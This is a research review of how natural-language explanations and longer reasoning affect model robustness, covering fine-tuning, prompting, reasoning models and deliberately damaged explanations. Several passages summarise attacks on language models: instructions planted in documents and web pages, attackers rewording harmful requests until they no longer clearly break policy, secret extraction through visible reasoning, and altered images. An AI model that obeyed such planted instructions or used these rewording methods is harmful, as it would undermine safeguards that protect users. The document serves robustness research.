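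Part of the improvement may come from a weak baseline. The LoRA classifier without reasons scored 1.67 points higher on the original dataset when Alderete and colleagues halved its learning rate, and they did not retrain the version with reasons for comparison. For full fine-tuning, the gain on the original dataset and the reduction in false alarms could be due to chance. The larger model scored 77.7% on WildJailbreak, higher than any of the small models, and wrongly flagged only 2.6% of the harmless requests. Training on its reasons may have passed on some of what it had learned about harmful requests, which a dataset of labels alone would not contain. Even so, explanations helped a fairly small model that had plenty of data, so they do not always cause the harm that Ross and colleagues found under similar conditions.

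Other recent studies have mixed results. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rate conversations, using 10,000 examples per dataset. Explanations reduced its error on held-out conversations in all 18 combinations of dataset and rating. Models trained on ratings alone often began to overfit after one pass through the data (they kept improving on the training examples but got worse on new ones), while models trained with explanations did not. The researchers call this robustness, but these tests included no attacks or planted cues. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, found that training with explanations sometimes lowers performance and sometimes improves reliability, and that both effects depend on the task's difficulty. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for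 Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) tested a method that teaches the model a general principle of the task. This method improved HANS scores after training on a small inference dataset, and training on machine-written explanations did not consistently match it.

Explanations can also teach a model to rely on spurious cues, which they are supposed to prevent. Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, studied small models that learn from the written reasoning of large ones. Some of that reasoning does not support its answer, and a small model trained on it can learn to connect question and answer through spurious cues. The researchers trained their models to answer from correct reasoning and to revise wrong reasoning, and report that this was effective on both familiar and unfamiliar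 test sets.

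## Large language models that reason before they answer

The fine-tuned models in the previous studies learned to explain from a thousand or more training examples, which changed their weights. A large language model can pick up the same format from its prompt without changing its weights. If the prompt contains a few solved examples, each with an input, an explanation and a label, the model usually writes an explanation and a label for a new input. Researchers call this in-context learning. An instruction such as "Let's think step by step" can produce explanations even without examples.

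If *D* stands for the examples in the prompt, the model produces an explanation *e* and a label *y* for the input *x* with the probability

*p*(*e* | *x*, *D*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *e*, *D*)

This is the same formula as for a fine-tuned model that explains first, with *D* added. The model still has the full input when it predicts the label, unlike the predictor in a two-stage pipeline, so it can give the right label after a bad explanation. Under this formula, the label need not depend on *e* at all.

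A model with two separate networks can still predict the label without relying on the explanation. Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?*, compared two arrangements on two sets of common-sense questions. In one, a language model wrote the explanation and a separately trained predictor received both the question and the explanation. In the other, a single model learned to write both the explanation and the answer. They then paired each question with an explanation from a different question. Accuracy fell further for the single model, while the separate predictor did almost as well as before. The predictor could still use the question, which it would not have received in a two-stage pipeline.

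### Worked examples with explanations

*Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations in the prompt make language models more robust. Each prompt contained eight worked examples, and the researchers repeated every test four times with different examples. For most of the inference tests, the examples came from e-SNLI. The five models were Mistral and Zephyr (7 billion parameters each), Vicuna (30 billion), Llama 2 (70 billion) and GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT.

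The study tested five models on eight adversarial datasets, whose examples researchers had built or selected to defeat common shortcuts. Nobody attacked the models directly. Seven of the datasets test natural language inference. They include HANS, ANLI and the hard SNLI pairs that Ross and colleagues also used. Others contain unusual negations, pairs that a simple word-based classifier mislabels, and pairs that break the usual link between a surface pattern and a label. One adds misspellings and irrelevant phrases. The eighth dataset, PAWS, tests whether models can tell if two questions with nearly the same words mean the same thing. The study therefore mostly measures robustness to spurious cues. It includes a little distracting text and no synonym attacks.

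The researchers compared prompts without explanations to three kinds of prompts with explanations. People wrote the explanations for the first kind. ChatGPT wrote them for the second kind from only an instruction and the correct label, and for the third it also received one human explanation per label as a guide. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | No explanations | Written by people | ChatGPT, unguided | ChatGPT, guided |
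|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 50.3 | 53.5 | 46.4 | 57.1 |
| Zephyr | 59.8 | 59.3 | 58.1 | 65.5 |
| Vicuna | 61.4 | 59.8 | 58.8 | 65.4 |
| Llama 2 | 60.3 | 57.7 | 48.1 | 63.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 69.7 |

Guided explanations helped every model, and GPT-3.5 gained the most. These averages slightly understate the gain in robustness because they include two ordinary test sets. They also count each of ANLI's three rounds separately. Across only the eight adversarial datasets, each counted once, GPT-3.5's average rises from 60.4% to 70.4% and Llama 2's from 58.0% to 61.5%.

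The gains were uneven. GPT-3.5 improved from 51.2% to 75.5% on the pairs that break surface patterns, but only from 56.1% to 59.6% on ANLI. On PAWS it improved from 42.9% to 54.0%, which is still poor for a question with two possible answers. Guided explanations also lowered Vicuna's accuracy by 5.5 points on the hard SNLI pairs, and Llama 2's by 5.4 points on the pairs that a word-based classifier gets wrong.

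Guided explanations also made accuracy depend less on which examples were in the prompt. When GPT-3.5 received examples from e-SNLI instead of ANLI's own training data, its accuracy on the first round of ANLI fell by 9.7 points without explanations and by 3.5 points with them. He and colleagues also tried methods that pick examples resembling the test input. The best of these raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs from 71.9% to 77.4%, but lowered it on the adversarial inference sets from 61.4% to 59.5%. With guided explanations, accuracy was 75.5% on the SNLI pairs and 69.8% on the adversarial sets.

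#### The explanations that people preferred

He and colleagues also had four people rate 100 explanations by ChatGPT and 100 by human annotators on a five-point scale, and three of them preferred ChatGPT's. Yet using unguided ChatGPT explanations in the prompt lowered the average accuracy of four of the five models. Llama 2 fell from 60.3% to 48.1%. The exception was GPT-3.5, which had written the explanations.

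The ratings are weaker evidence than they appear, because the raters were four of the paper's authors. They also rated a mixture of guided and unguided explanations, so their preference does not apply specifically to the unguided ones, which hurt performance. Human explanations did not reliably help either, since they lowered the average scores of Zephyr, Vicuna and Llama 2.

The researchers attribute the drop in accuracy to the length of the explanations. The unguided explanations were longer, and models that copied this style wrote long explanations that contradicted themselves and led to wrong labels. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for shorter explanations, averaging 27 tokens (words or parts of words), accuracy rose from 46.4% to 56.2% for Mistral, from 58.1% to 62.3% for Zephyr and from 58.8% to 63.4% for Vicuna. All three then did better than with no explanations. The researchers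 did not report this test for Llama 2, which had lost the most accuracy. Asking for shorter explanations may also have changed their content, so length may not be the only cause.

He and colleagues found a different problem with human explanations, which was that models given them tended to repeat the premise and hypothesis. In one test pair, the premise is "None of them supported her" and the hypothesis is that one of them did. Given human examples, Zephyr restated the premise and concluded that "one of them did not support her". Given guided ChatGPT examples, it wrote that the hypothesis contradicts the premise.

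This example hardly supports the researchers' description of the guided explanations as more meaningful. A bare statement that two sentences contradict each other is the kind of empty template that Camburu and colleagues made their workers rewrite. In a second example, the guided version calls the hypothesis "a direct result of the premise" and names the label, but gives no reason. This explanation may help the model simply because it clearly states the right label.

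The content of the explanations still matters, since mismatched explanations made GPT-3.5 less accurate than no explanations. Vicuna also did better with explanations from stronger models, and worst with human ones. On the inference tests, it averaged 60.3% with its own guided explanations, 62.1% with Llama 2's, 63.5% with ChatGPT's and about 56.6% with human explanations.

Seven evaluators rated 280 explanations that GPT-3.5 wrote during testing, and were satisfied or extremely satisfied with 85.9% of them. The sample contained only correctly labelled examples, so it does not show whether good explanations go with correct labels. He et al. also warn against treating these explanations as faithful without further testing.

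### An explanation for every label

A model that writes one explanation may commit to a label before considering the others. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, used a four-step method that changes the prompt so that the model writes an explanation for each possible label before it chooses.

1. Take eight labelled examples. For each one, ask GPT-4o to explain why each possible label would be right, including the wrong labels.
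2. Put the examples in the prompt, each with its explanations followed by the correct label.
3. Add the new input and an instruction to explore the reasoning behind all the labels and select the one with the most valid reasoning.
4. The model writes one explanation per label, and then a label.

For three labels, the explanations are ***r*** = (*r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃), and the model picks the label *y* with the highest *p*(*y* | ***r***, *x*).

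Honda and Oka tested five models on eight adversarial test sets, counting ANLI's three rounds separately. Five of the other test sets also appeared in He and colleagues' study. The table gives averages calculated from Honda and Oka's results. "Ordinary data" means SNLI and the question pairs that PAWS was built from.

| Model | Adversarial: no explanation | Adversarial: one explanation | Adversarial: one per label | Ordinary data: no explanation → one per label |
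|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.3 | 74.5 | 77.2 | 87.3 → 84.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.4 | 74.3 | 76.3 | 86.4 → 81.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.7 | 71.4 | 75.3 | 84.1 → 82.8 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 70.3 | 72.7 | 74.8 | 83.3 → 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8 billion) | 58.9 | 61.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 → 70.1 |

Explaining every label gave the best average for all five models on adversarial data, but four of them did worse on ordinary data. Phi-4 gained 4.5 points on adversarial data and lost 7.7 on ordinary data. As with the two-stage pipelines, this trade would be worthwhile only if a developer expected a good deal of misleading input. The method also costs more, at about $0.0043 per input for GPT-4o, compared with $0.0017 for one explanation and $0.0009 for none.

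Averaged over the three rounds of ANLI, GPT-4o scored 64.4% with no explanation and 68.2% with one. It scored about the same, 68.8%, when the worked examples had no explanations and the prompt told it to think step by step, so for this model the example explanations added nothing beyond the instruction to reason. It scored 69.0% when it sampled three explanations for each input and took a majority vote, and 70.9% with one explanation per label. Three samples and three labels require roughly similar amounts of text, so the additional 1.9 points probably come from what the explanations cover. The difference is small, but it appears in all three rounds.

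In one ANLI pair, the premise describes an equation named after the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, and the hypothesis calls Chandrasekhar very influential. With one explanation, GPT-4o noted that the premise did not establish how influential the scientist was, and answered "neutral". With three, it wrote that having an equation named after you suggests influence, and chose entailment, the correct label in the dataset. In 24 of the 42 cases where the two methods disagreed, one explanation led to "neutral" and three led to another label. The reverse happened in 14. With three explanations, the model sometimes used outside knowledge that the task does not allow.

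In this method, two of every three explanations in an inference example support a wrong label, so many are weak. In one example in the prompt, the explanation for entailment relies on the word "upcoming" as evidence that a film came out in 2018. Such an explanation would be harmful in a two-stage pipeline, where the predictor would turn it directly into a label. In this method, the model compares it with the alternatives and can check all of them against the input. The quality of each explanation therefore matters less than the model's ability to tell which is best. Consistent with this, Honda and Oka found larger gains in more capable models.

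### Models trained to reason at length

Since 2024, developers have trained language models to write long reasoning before they answer. These reasoning models are also explain-then-predict models, whose explanations can be thousands of words long. Users can often set the amount of reasoning, so researchers can test one model on the same input with different amounts. This avoids the differences in size and training that complicate comparisons between the earlier designs.

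Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, ran the first large experiments of this kind at OpenAI, on o1-preview and o1-mini. In their simplest test, the prompt contains a mathematics problem and a block of text that the model is told to ignore. An attacker writes this text to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. The attacks included long lists of examples with wrong answers, a program that revises its attack after each failure, and inputs optimised with access to the network. In a more realistic test, the researchers planted instructions on web pages that the model read to answer a question.

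In most of these settings, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks or described the attacks to them. In a few cases, the rate first rose with a little more computation, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to carry out the attacker's instructions.

More reasoning increased robustness against a fixed collection of 35 known attack techniques, but not against an attacker who kept rewording requests for harmful information. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to ambiguous rules. An attacker can remove the harmful intent from a request until a helpful answer no longer clearly breaks a policy, and then reasoning longer about the policy gives the model no reason to refuse.

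Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was doing. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels, 15.6 to 16.8 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. When the testers reused attacks that had worked at one level, 36% succeeded against the lowest level and 19% against the highest. The improvement is useful, but 19% is still far above the near-zero rates in the arithmetic tests.

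#### Hidden and visible reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment with 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of the reasoning directly, with limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If the reasoning reached the limit, they cut it off and made the model answer. If it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" so that it continued.

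They first tested instructions planted in a document that the model has to process. As the limit on reasoning length increased, the share of these instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Its success at keeping a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. More reasoning made little difference on openly harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every length. The researchers point out that the prompts in the first two tests stated explicitly what to ignore or protect, so the model had a clear rule to apply when it reasoned for longer.

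The results reversed when Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning itself for forbidden content. By this measure, the robustness of one 14-billion-parameter model to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. They give a simple argument for this. If every token has at least a probability *p* of revealing something forbidden, whatever came before it, the chance that a text of *L* tokens reveals something is at least

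1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

With *p* at one in 10,000, that is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret only has to appear once in visible reasoning to be leaked, but a planted instruction that appears there cannot change the final answer unless the model acts on it, as the researchers acknowledge. Hiding the reasoning does not fully solve the problem, because some models can use tools while they reason. In a simulated test, Phi-4's reasoning version avoided unsafe tool calls in 100% of cases at 100 tokens, but in only about 87% at 8,000 tokens. A two-stage pipeline also exposes its explanation, but that explanation is one sentence and cannot trigger any action.

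#### Stronger attacks

Reasoning can help only if the model can still make sense of the altered input. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note that OpenAI's gains were much smaller for images that an attacker had altered. Even with the most reasoning, these images fooled the model 39% of the time, down from 46%. They propose that extra computation helps more when the attacked data resemble the model's training data.

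To test this, they compared three models that answer questions about images, one with no training on attacked images, one with some and one with a lot. An attacker with full access to each network altered an image to make the model produce a chosen sentence. The robustness score measured how improbable that sentence remained, with higher scores meaning more robust. An instruction to ignore text in the image raised the score after 100 attack steps from 13.5 to 21.2 for the most robust model, but lowered it from 6.4 to 2.9 for the least robust. Each figure averages only two runs, but the gap between the models is large.

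In one of their examples, a model had to identify a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, in an attacked image. The ordinary version mentioned the snout four times in its reasoning, but wrote that it was absent and answered incorrectly. After the researchers made the image-processing part more robust, the model mentioned the snout 28 times. The two-stage pipelines failed in a similar way when their explainers misread unusual synonyms. When a model misreads its input, further reasoning is unlikely to correct the mistake.

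### Results from 2026

Several newer studies find that reasoning helps when the model must infer something. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested requests whose harmful meaning appears only when the model combines pieces of a long text. The open model GPT-oss-20b responded safely to 7% of them at low reasoning effort, 60% at medium and 76% at high. Its rate of failing to identify the harm fell from 72.7% to 13.0%. This fits the flat results for openly harmful requests, which require no such inference.

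In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested nine leading reasoning models in conversations that pressed them to change their answers. Most were significantly more consistent than models not trained to reason, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. Self-doubt and conformity to the user's opinion accounted for half of the failures. A defence based on the model's confidence, which works for ordinary language models, failed for these models because long reasoning made them overconfident.

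Reasoning has helped less on plain classification, which is closer to the tasks of the earlier explain-then-predict models. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) compared seven reasoning strategies across ten language models and five text-classification datasets, and found no general benefit. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) used Gemini, Claude and GPT models to classify prompts as attacks or harmless. Every model did better with its reasoning mode off. But the researchers allowed only a small amount of reasoning, so more might have changed the result.

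#### Whether the reasoning changes the decision

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested whether reasoning affects a model's decision to refuse a request, using four open reasoning models, 2,500 harmful requests and at least 2,885 harmless ones. They trained a simple classifier to predict refusal from the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Given one request that the model later refused and one that it answered, the classifier ranked the two correctly 84% to 95% of the time. A classifier given only the token itself did little better than guessing.

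Predictability alone does not show that the reasoning is useless, because a model could reliably need its reasoning to reach a predictable decision. The researchers therefore cut the reasoning off at different points and sampled eight answers from each. If a share *q* of the answers are refusals, the quantity

4*q*(1 − *q*)

is 1 when the answers are evenly split and 0 when they all agree. Its average was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the reasoning. A value of 0.2 corresponds to about 95 answers out of 100 going the same way. Forcing the models to continue past their natural stopping point did not change this.

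The first fifth of the reasoning might still improve decisions. Ri and colleagues tested this by switching reasoning off. The usual decision stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. Where it changed, three of the four models complied more with both harmful and harmless requests, and GPT-oss-20b refused more of both. Reasoning therefore influenced some decisions, but it mostly made the models more or less cautious without making them better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

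Some of the written reasoning switches between sentences that favour refusal and sentences that favour compliance, as if the model were weighing the request, but about 74% of these switches came when at least 95% of the sampled answers already agreed. The study covers only refusals by fairly small models, so it does not contradict the large gains on tasks with explicit rules or hidden inferences.

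### Separating length from content

Most of these experiments vary the amount of reasoning, which also changes its content. For example, a model limited to 100 tokens may not have room to restate the rule it should follow. The gains therefore do not show that longer reasoning in itself makes models more robust, and several results suggest that it does not.

In the OpenAI experiments, higher effort settings made the models more robust on average. But at every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most computation than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues found that the model was often stuck in unproductive loops in these high-computation cases. Confusing inputs may also cause both long reasoning and mistakes, so the comparison does not prove that longer reasoning made the attacks more successful.

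The same caution applies to *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), which added irrelevant or misleading material to 11 sets of problems. It found that accuracy declined as reasoning grew longer, and that the models focused disproportionately on the distracting text. It reports a fall in performance of up to 80%, but this partly reflects its averaging method, which gives great weight to the lowest scores. An ordinary average of the same model's scores falls by about 45%.

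*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) used prompts to control how long models reasoned. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy on tasks designed for the study, but had a mostly neutral or positive effect on nine older tasks that larger models had struggled with. The effect evidently depends on whether the extra reasoning leads the model towards the relevant information or away from it.

*RAPO* (2026) provides evidence that the content of reasoning matters. On one set of attacks, 27.9% of the model's reasoning concerned safety when it refused, compared with 15.7% when the attack succeeded. More complex attacks reduced this share. However, this is only a correlation. A model that is about to refuse will naturally write more about safety, so the decision to refuse could be causing the reasoning about safety.

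To test the effect of the response's text more directly, McDonald and colleagues wrote the opening of the model's response themselves. The opening described the image and ignored the text in it, as the instructions required. For models with little initial robustness, attacks succeeded as easily as they did without the instructions or the opening, so the opening did not protect models that could not follow the instructions on the attacked image.

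Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, rewarding one version only for correct answers and another also for reasoning that identified the helpful information among the distractions. With misleading material that resembled the question, the average score was 24.6 before training, 31.5 after rewards for answers alone and 33.4 after both rewards. With irrelevant conversations, the scores were 34.8, 39.2 and 40.8. With irrelevant documents, they were 35.7, 38.1 and 55.5, although the individual results reported for the 55.5 average only 44.7. Adding the reward for reasoning improved the score in all three cases, but with misleading material and irrelevant conversations, most of the improvement came from rewarding correct answers.

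## What happens when explanations are wrong, shuffled or random

The explainers that Koulakos and colleagues tested were right most of the time. Other researchers have damaged explanations on purpose, which shows more about how bad explanations can get before they stop helping. They did this in the training data, in a language model's prompt, or in the text that a separate predictor receives after training. The place matters because a model can learn to discount bad explanations only if they appear during its training.

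### Shuffled explanations in the training data

One sceptical view is that the content of explanations hardly matters in training. Having to write extra text could act as regularisation, a constraint that keeps a model from fitting the quirks of its training data too closely. If so, a model should gain nearly as much from uninformative explanations as from informative ones.

Ross and colleagues tested this hypothesis on four of their label-first models. They kept 1,000 training pairs and their labels but shuffled the explanations among the pairs. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, compared with the same model trained on labels alone. The first figure in each cell is for the original explanations and the second is for the shuffled ones.

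| Model | Counterfactual pairs | SNLI-Hard | Misleading cue words | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | +1.04 / −5.60 | −0.18 / −5.60 | +1.41 / −4.40 | +0.96 / −0.21 |
| GPT-2 medium | +0.80 / −2.45 | +0.59 / −3.72 | +3.61 / 0.00 | +1.42 / +0.96 |
| BART-large | +1.75 / −2.11 | +1.56 / −1.81 | +2.04 / −2.51 | +0.44 / +0.86 |
| T5-large | +0.62 / −0.23 | −0.10 / −0.75 | −0.42 / −2.62 | −1.13 / +3.02 |

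On the first three tests, shuffled explanations never did better than no explanations and usually did worse, so regularisation alone cannot account for the gains from the original explanations. On HANS, shuffled explanations raised the scores of BART-large and T5-large. But HANS is a weak test of whether shuffling does harm, because all four models score between 50% and 53% without explanations, about as well as guessing, and so had almost no robustness of this kind to lose. Only T5-large's gain of 3.02 points is clearly larger than its standard error, and the researchers do not explain it.

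Besides removing information, shuffling may do damage by pairing labels with explanations that contradict them. Ross and colleagues don't mention restricting the shuffle to pairs with the same label. If they didn't restrict it, about two thirds of the explanations came from pairs with a different label, and many would contradict the label they followed.

True explanations can also hurt. For the common-sense questions, Ross and colleagues compared explanations of why the right answer is right, explanations of why the wrong answers are wrong, and texts combining both. For a question about where to get a dog, the first type describes what pet stores sell, and the second points out that a rug is a floor covering. With 1,000 examples, explaining the right answer raised BART-large's accuracy by 2.2 points, explaining the wrong answers lowered it by 4.1, and combining both lowered it by 2.3. The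 second and third types were longer, but accuracy still fell when the researchers cut them to the maximum length of the first. They suggest that an explanation helps more when it is closely related to the right answer. However, GPT-2 medium gained from all three types, and most from the combined text.

### Random text and accuracies near zero

Kavumba and colleagues replaced the explanations with text that was not written to explain anything. They trained T0 on 20,000 e-SNLI pairs, three times for each type of text, and measured its accuracy on ordinary pairs that it had not trained on. Some of the replacements were sentences that a program picked from a collection of books because they were similar or dissimilar to the premise and hypothesis.

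| Text that T0 learned to write after the label | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original explanations | 91.6 |
| Nothing | 88.4 |
| Similar sentences from books | 59.1 |
| Random characters | 21.0 |
| Dissimilar sentences from books | 0.04 |
| Random words | 0.0 |

Kavumba and colleagues conclude that explanations have to be related to the input. But the lowest scores probably reflect a broken output format rather than how well T0 understood the sentences. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time. To score zero, T0 would have to consistently avoid the right label or write something that contains no recognisable label. The training labels were still correct, so training should not have taught T0 to avoid them. The researchers do not discuss this possibility or print any outputs from these models.

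Training with this format could fail when the explanations are random, because the training loss is summed over every word in the output. Suppose the label is followed by ten words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 30,000. No model can reduce the average loss on such a word below ln 30,000, or about 10.3, so the ten words contribute at least 103. Guessing among three labels adds ln 3, about 1.1. Learning the task perfectly would therefore reduce the total loss by only about 1%, while the random words would keep pushing the weights in arbitrary directions.

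Ross and colleagues' shuffled explanations caused no such collapse. They were still ordinary e-SNLI sentences, which often follow a few templates and are easier to predict than random words. Ross and colleagues also trained the models in the plain format, on label-only copies of the same pairs.

Researchers could find out how much understanding T0 lost by comparing the probabilities it gives to the three labels at the point where the label belongs, even if the model no longer writes a label there. Until someone does, the score of 59.1% is the most informative of the low results, because it shows that a sentence on a similar topic that explains nothing can be far worse than no sentence at all. Kavumba and colleagues also take these results as confirmation that explanations improve adversarial robustness, but the test pairs were ordinary, so the results only concern accuracy.

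### Irrelevant explanations that match the label

Ludan and colleagues used a milder shuffle, exchanging explanations only among examples with the same label, so an explanation could be irrelevant to its input without contradicting the answer. They tested Davinci, which explains before it answers, on two tasks with three of their planted cues. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Labels alone | Irrelevant explanations | Real explanations |
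|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 68.1 | 72.6 | 79.7 |
| e-SNLI | 75.4 | 76.6 | 84.3 |

Averaged over both tasks, irrelevant explanations raised accuracy by 2.85 points and real ones by 10.25. The small gain on e-SNLI is not reliable. Irrelevant explanations raised accuracy by 6.8 points with the cue based on clusters of meaning and by 2.4 with the cue based on length, but lowered it by 5.6 with the present-tense cue. The label-only accuracy for the present-tense cue is 85.8% in this comparison but 76.0% in the main results, and using the 76.0% figure would change the average considerably.

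On CREAK, the model followed cues more closely with irrelevant explanations than with real ones, if the sign of the correlations between predictions and cues is ignored. The average correlation is then 0.401 with irrelevant explanations, compared with 0.253 with real ones. With the sign included, the average for irrelevant explanations falls to 0.116, which makes them seem better than real ones at stopping the model from following cues. It falls because the correlation for the cluster cue is −0.427, which cancels out positive correlations for the other two. That negative sign may mean nothing, because the numbering of the clusters is arbitrary.

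Ludan and colleagues suggest that irrelevant explanations "distract" the model from the cues, which is close to the regularisation hypothesis. However, these explanations still contain information about the label. In e-SNLI, the form of an explanation often reveals its label, which gives the model a second signal that agrees with the right answer. This may help explain why this shuffling helped somewhat while the shuffling by Ross and colleagues hurt. The two studies also differ in model size, output order and type of cue, so we cannot isolate the cause by comparing them. Regularisation seems to provide at most a minor part of the benefit when a planted cue is perfect.

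### Explanations written by a model

Explanations written by a model can contain errors, but they are usually about the right input. Ludan and colleagues started with ten examples that people had explained, then had Davinci explain new examples in the same style, giving it the correct label each time. They added its explanations to the pool used for later prompts and continued until every training example had an explanation.

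Training on these machine-written explanations raised accuracy by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, about four fifths of the gains from human explanations (10.0 and 13.1). Explanations therefore need not come from people to protect a model against planted cues. The researchers did not grade the quality of the machine-written explanations, so the result does not show how many errors the training tolerated.

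*Shape of Thought* (2025) tested fine-tuning on model-written reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, which developers usually throw away. This could improve performance on reasoning tasks more than fine-tuning on correct reasoning written by people. Model-written text is closer to what the trained model would write itself, and a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many correct steps. The finding shows that an explanation with a serious error can still be useful for training, but it does not cover resistance to attacks.

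### Mismatched explanations in the prompt

He and colleagues damaged the explanations in the prompt without changing the model's weights. They started with the guided ChatGPT explanations, which had helped GPT-3.5 most, and swapped them among the worked examples. GPT-3.5 then did substantially worse than with no explanations on test sets including unusual negations, the hard SNLI pairs and the first two rounds of ANLI. Explanations that people had written for unrelated training examples had the same effect.

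Swapping explanations between examples leaves the same sentences in the prompt, so the original gain cannot come merely from a longer prompt or from useful words appearing somewhere in it. The gain requires each explanation to be paired with its own example. This result is clearer than those of most of the training experiments, although He and colleagues tested only one model.

A wrong explanation can be less harmful than a mismatched one. Honda and Oka's prompts improved accuracy on adversarial data even though most of their explanations supported wrong labels, perhaps because the explanations were at least about the right sentences. Ludan and colleagues also cite two 2022 studies of prompts. Wang and others found that the relevance of explanations plays a central role, and Lampinen and others found that explanations selected by hand for quality helped substantially more than unselected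 ones. Explanations may thus need to be relevant to help at all, but their quality still affects how much they help.

### Bad explanations given to the predictor

A predictor that has learned from good explanations may fail when it receives bad ones. Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) studied this with two networks in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*. GPT-2 writes an explanation, and BERT receives both the explanation and the original input, unlike the predictor in a two-stage pipeline.

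They used e-SNLI and ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with five possible answers each. For ECQA, BERT takes one answer at a time and classifies the explanation as justifying or refuting it. The answer with the highest "justify" score is the system's prediction. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Explanations in training | Explanations at test time | ECQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 33.8 | 89.8 |
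| Human | Human | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| Human | Generated | 25.3 | 84.4 |
| Human, then generated | Generated | 46.0 | 86.6 |

Human explanations make the right answer so clear that a predictor trained on them can answer correctly while making little use of the question. When Kunz and colleagues gave this predictor GPT-2's explanations, its accuracy on ECQA fell to near the 20% expected from guessing, well below its accuracy without explanations. Further training on generated explanations raised its accuracy to 46.0%. The explanations were no better, so the predictor must have learned when to rely less on them.

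The failure looks less severe when each judgement of "justify" or "refute" is scored separately. With generated explanations, the predictor trained on human explanations had an F1 score of 51.4, against 37.8 for the predictor that had no explanations. The collapse in accuracy means that the predictor could not pick the best of five answers, but it still had some useful information.

Kunz and colleagues also trained a predictor only on generated explanations and then gave it human ones. Its accuracy rose from 40.6% to 52.2%, so it benefited somewhat from better explanations. But it remained far below the 94.5% of the predictor trained on human explanations. Training on unreliable explanations seems to protect a predictor from bad explanations, but also to make it use good ones less.

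On e-SNLI, the system was less accurate with generated explanations than with none, even after the extra training. But that training recovered about 2 points, which suggests that the pipelines of Koulakos and colleagues might become more accurate if their predictor were trained on the explainer's own output. Their predictor doesn't receive the original sentences, though, so it is less able to correct a bad explanation.

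#### The explanations that people rated higher

Kunz and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-2, one trained only to write explanations and the other trained to predict the label as well. Three of the researchers rated 200 samples from each dataset. For ECQA, they found valid reasoning in 28.5% of the first version's explanations and 10.7% of the second's. They judged 44.3% of the first version's explanations factually correct, compared with 33.3% of the second's.

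These large differences had almost no effect on the predictor's accuracy, which after the extra training was 46.0% with explanations from the first version and 46.8% with those from the second. People's judgements of validity and correctness were therefore a poor guide to how useful the explanations were.

Kunz and colleagues suggest that even false statements can provide useful context. In one example, the question is how an archaeologist felt on seeing artifacts known to be fake, and the candidate answer is "painful memories". The first version of GPT-2 generated a sensible explanation, that painful memories are not a feeling. The second generated an irrelevant sentence about a person who fears being embarrassed, but the words "fear" and "embarrassed" might help the predictor identify other answers. The second version's text might also reflect its own label prediction, since it had also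 learned to predict labels. The researchers did not test either possibility.

The ratings are also uncertain. The three raters agreed only weakly on whether ECQA's human explanations were valid, and accepted just 49.0% of them. This study found no connection between ratings and accuracy on ordinary test questions, but it did not test whether ratings are connected to robustness.

### Reasoning that belongs to another problem

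All the mismatched explanations so far did worse than relevant ones, but the opposite happened in experiments on mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained language models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through a maze. Before giving the path, each model writes a trace, a step-by-step record of a search by the standard algorithm A*. A program can check whether each step of a trace is valid, but it can't do this for explanations in ordinary sentences.

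The researchers then swapped the traces among 500,000 training mazes, but each maze kept its own correct path. The resulting models never generated a valid trace for the maze they were solving. The table gives the percentage of mazes for which each model found a valid path. Wilson and depth-first mazes have no loops, but the other two types can.

| Training mazes and traces | Wilson | Depth-first | Caves | Random walls |
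|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no trace | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
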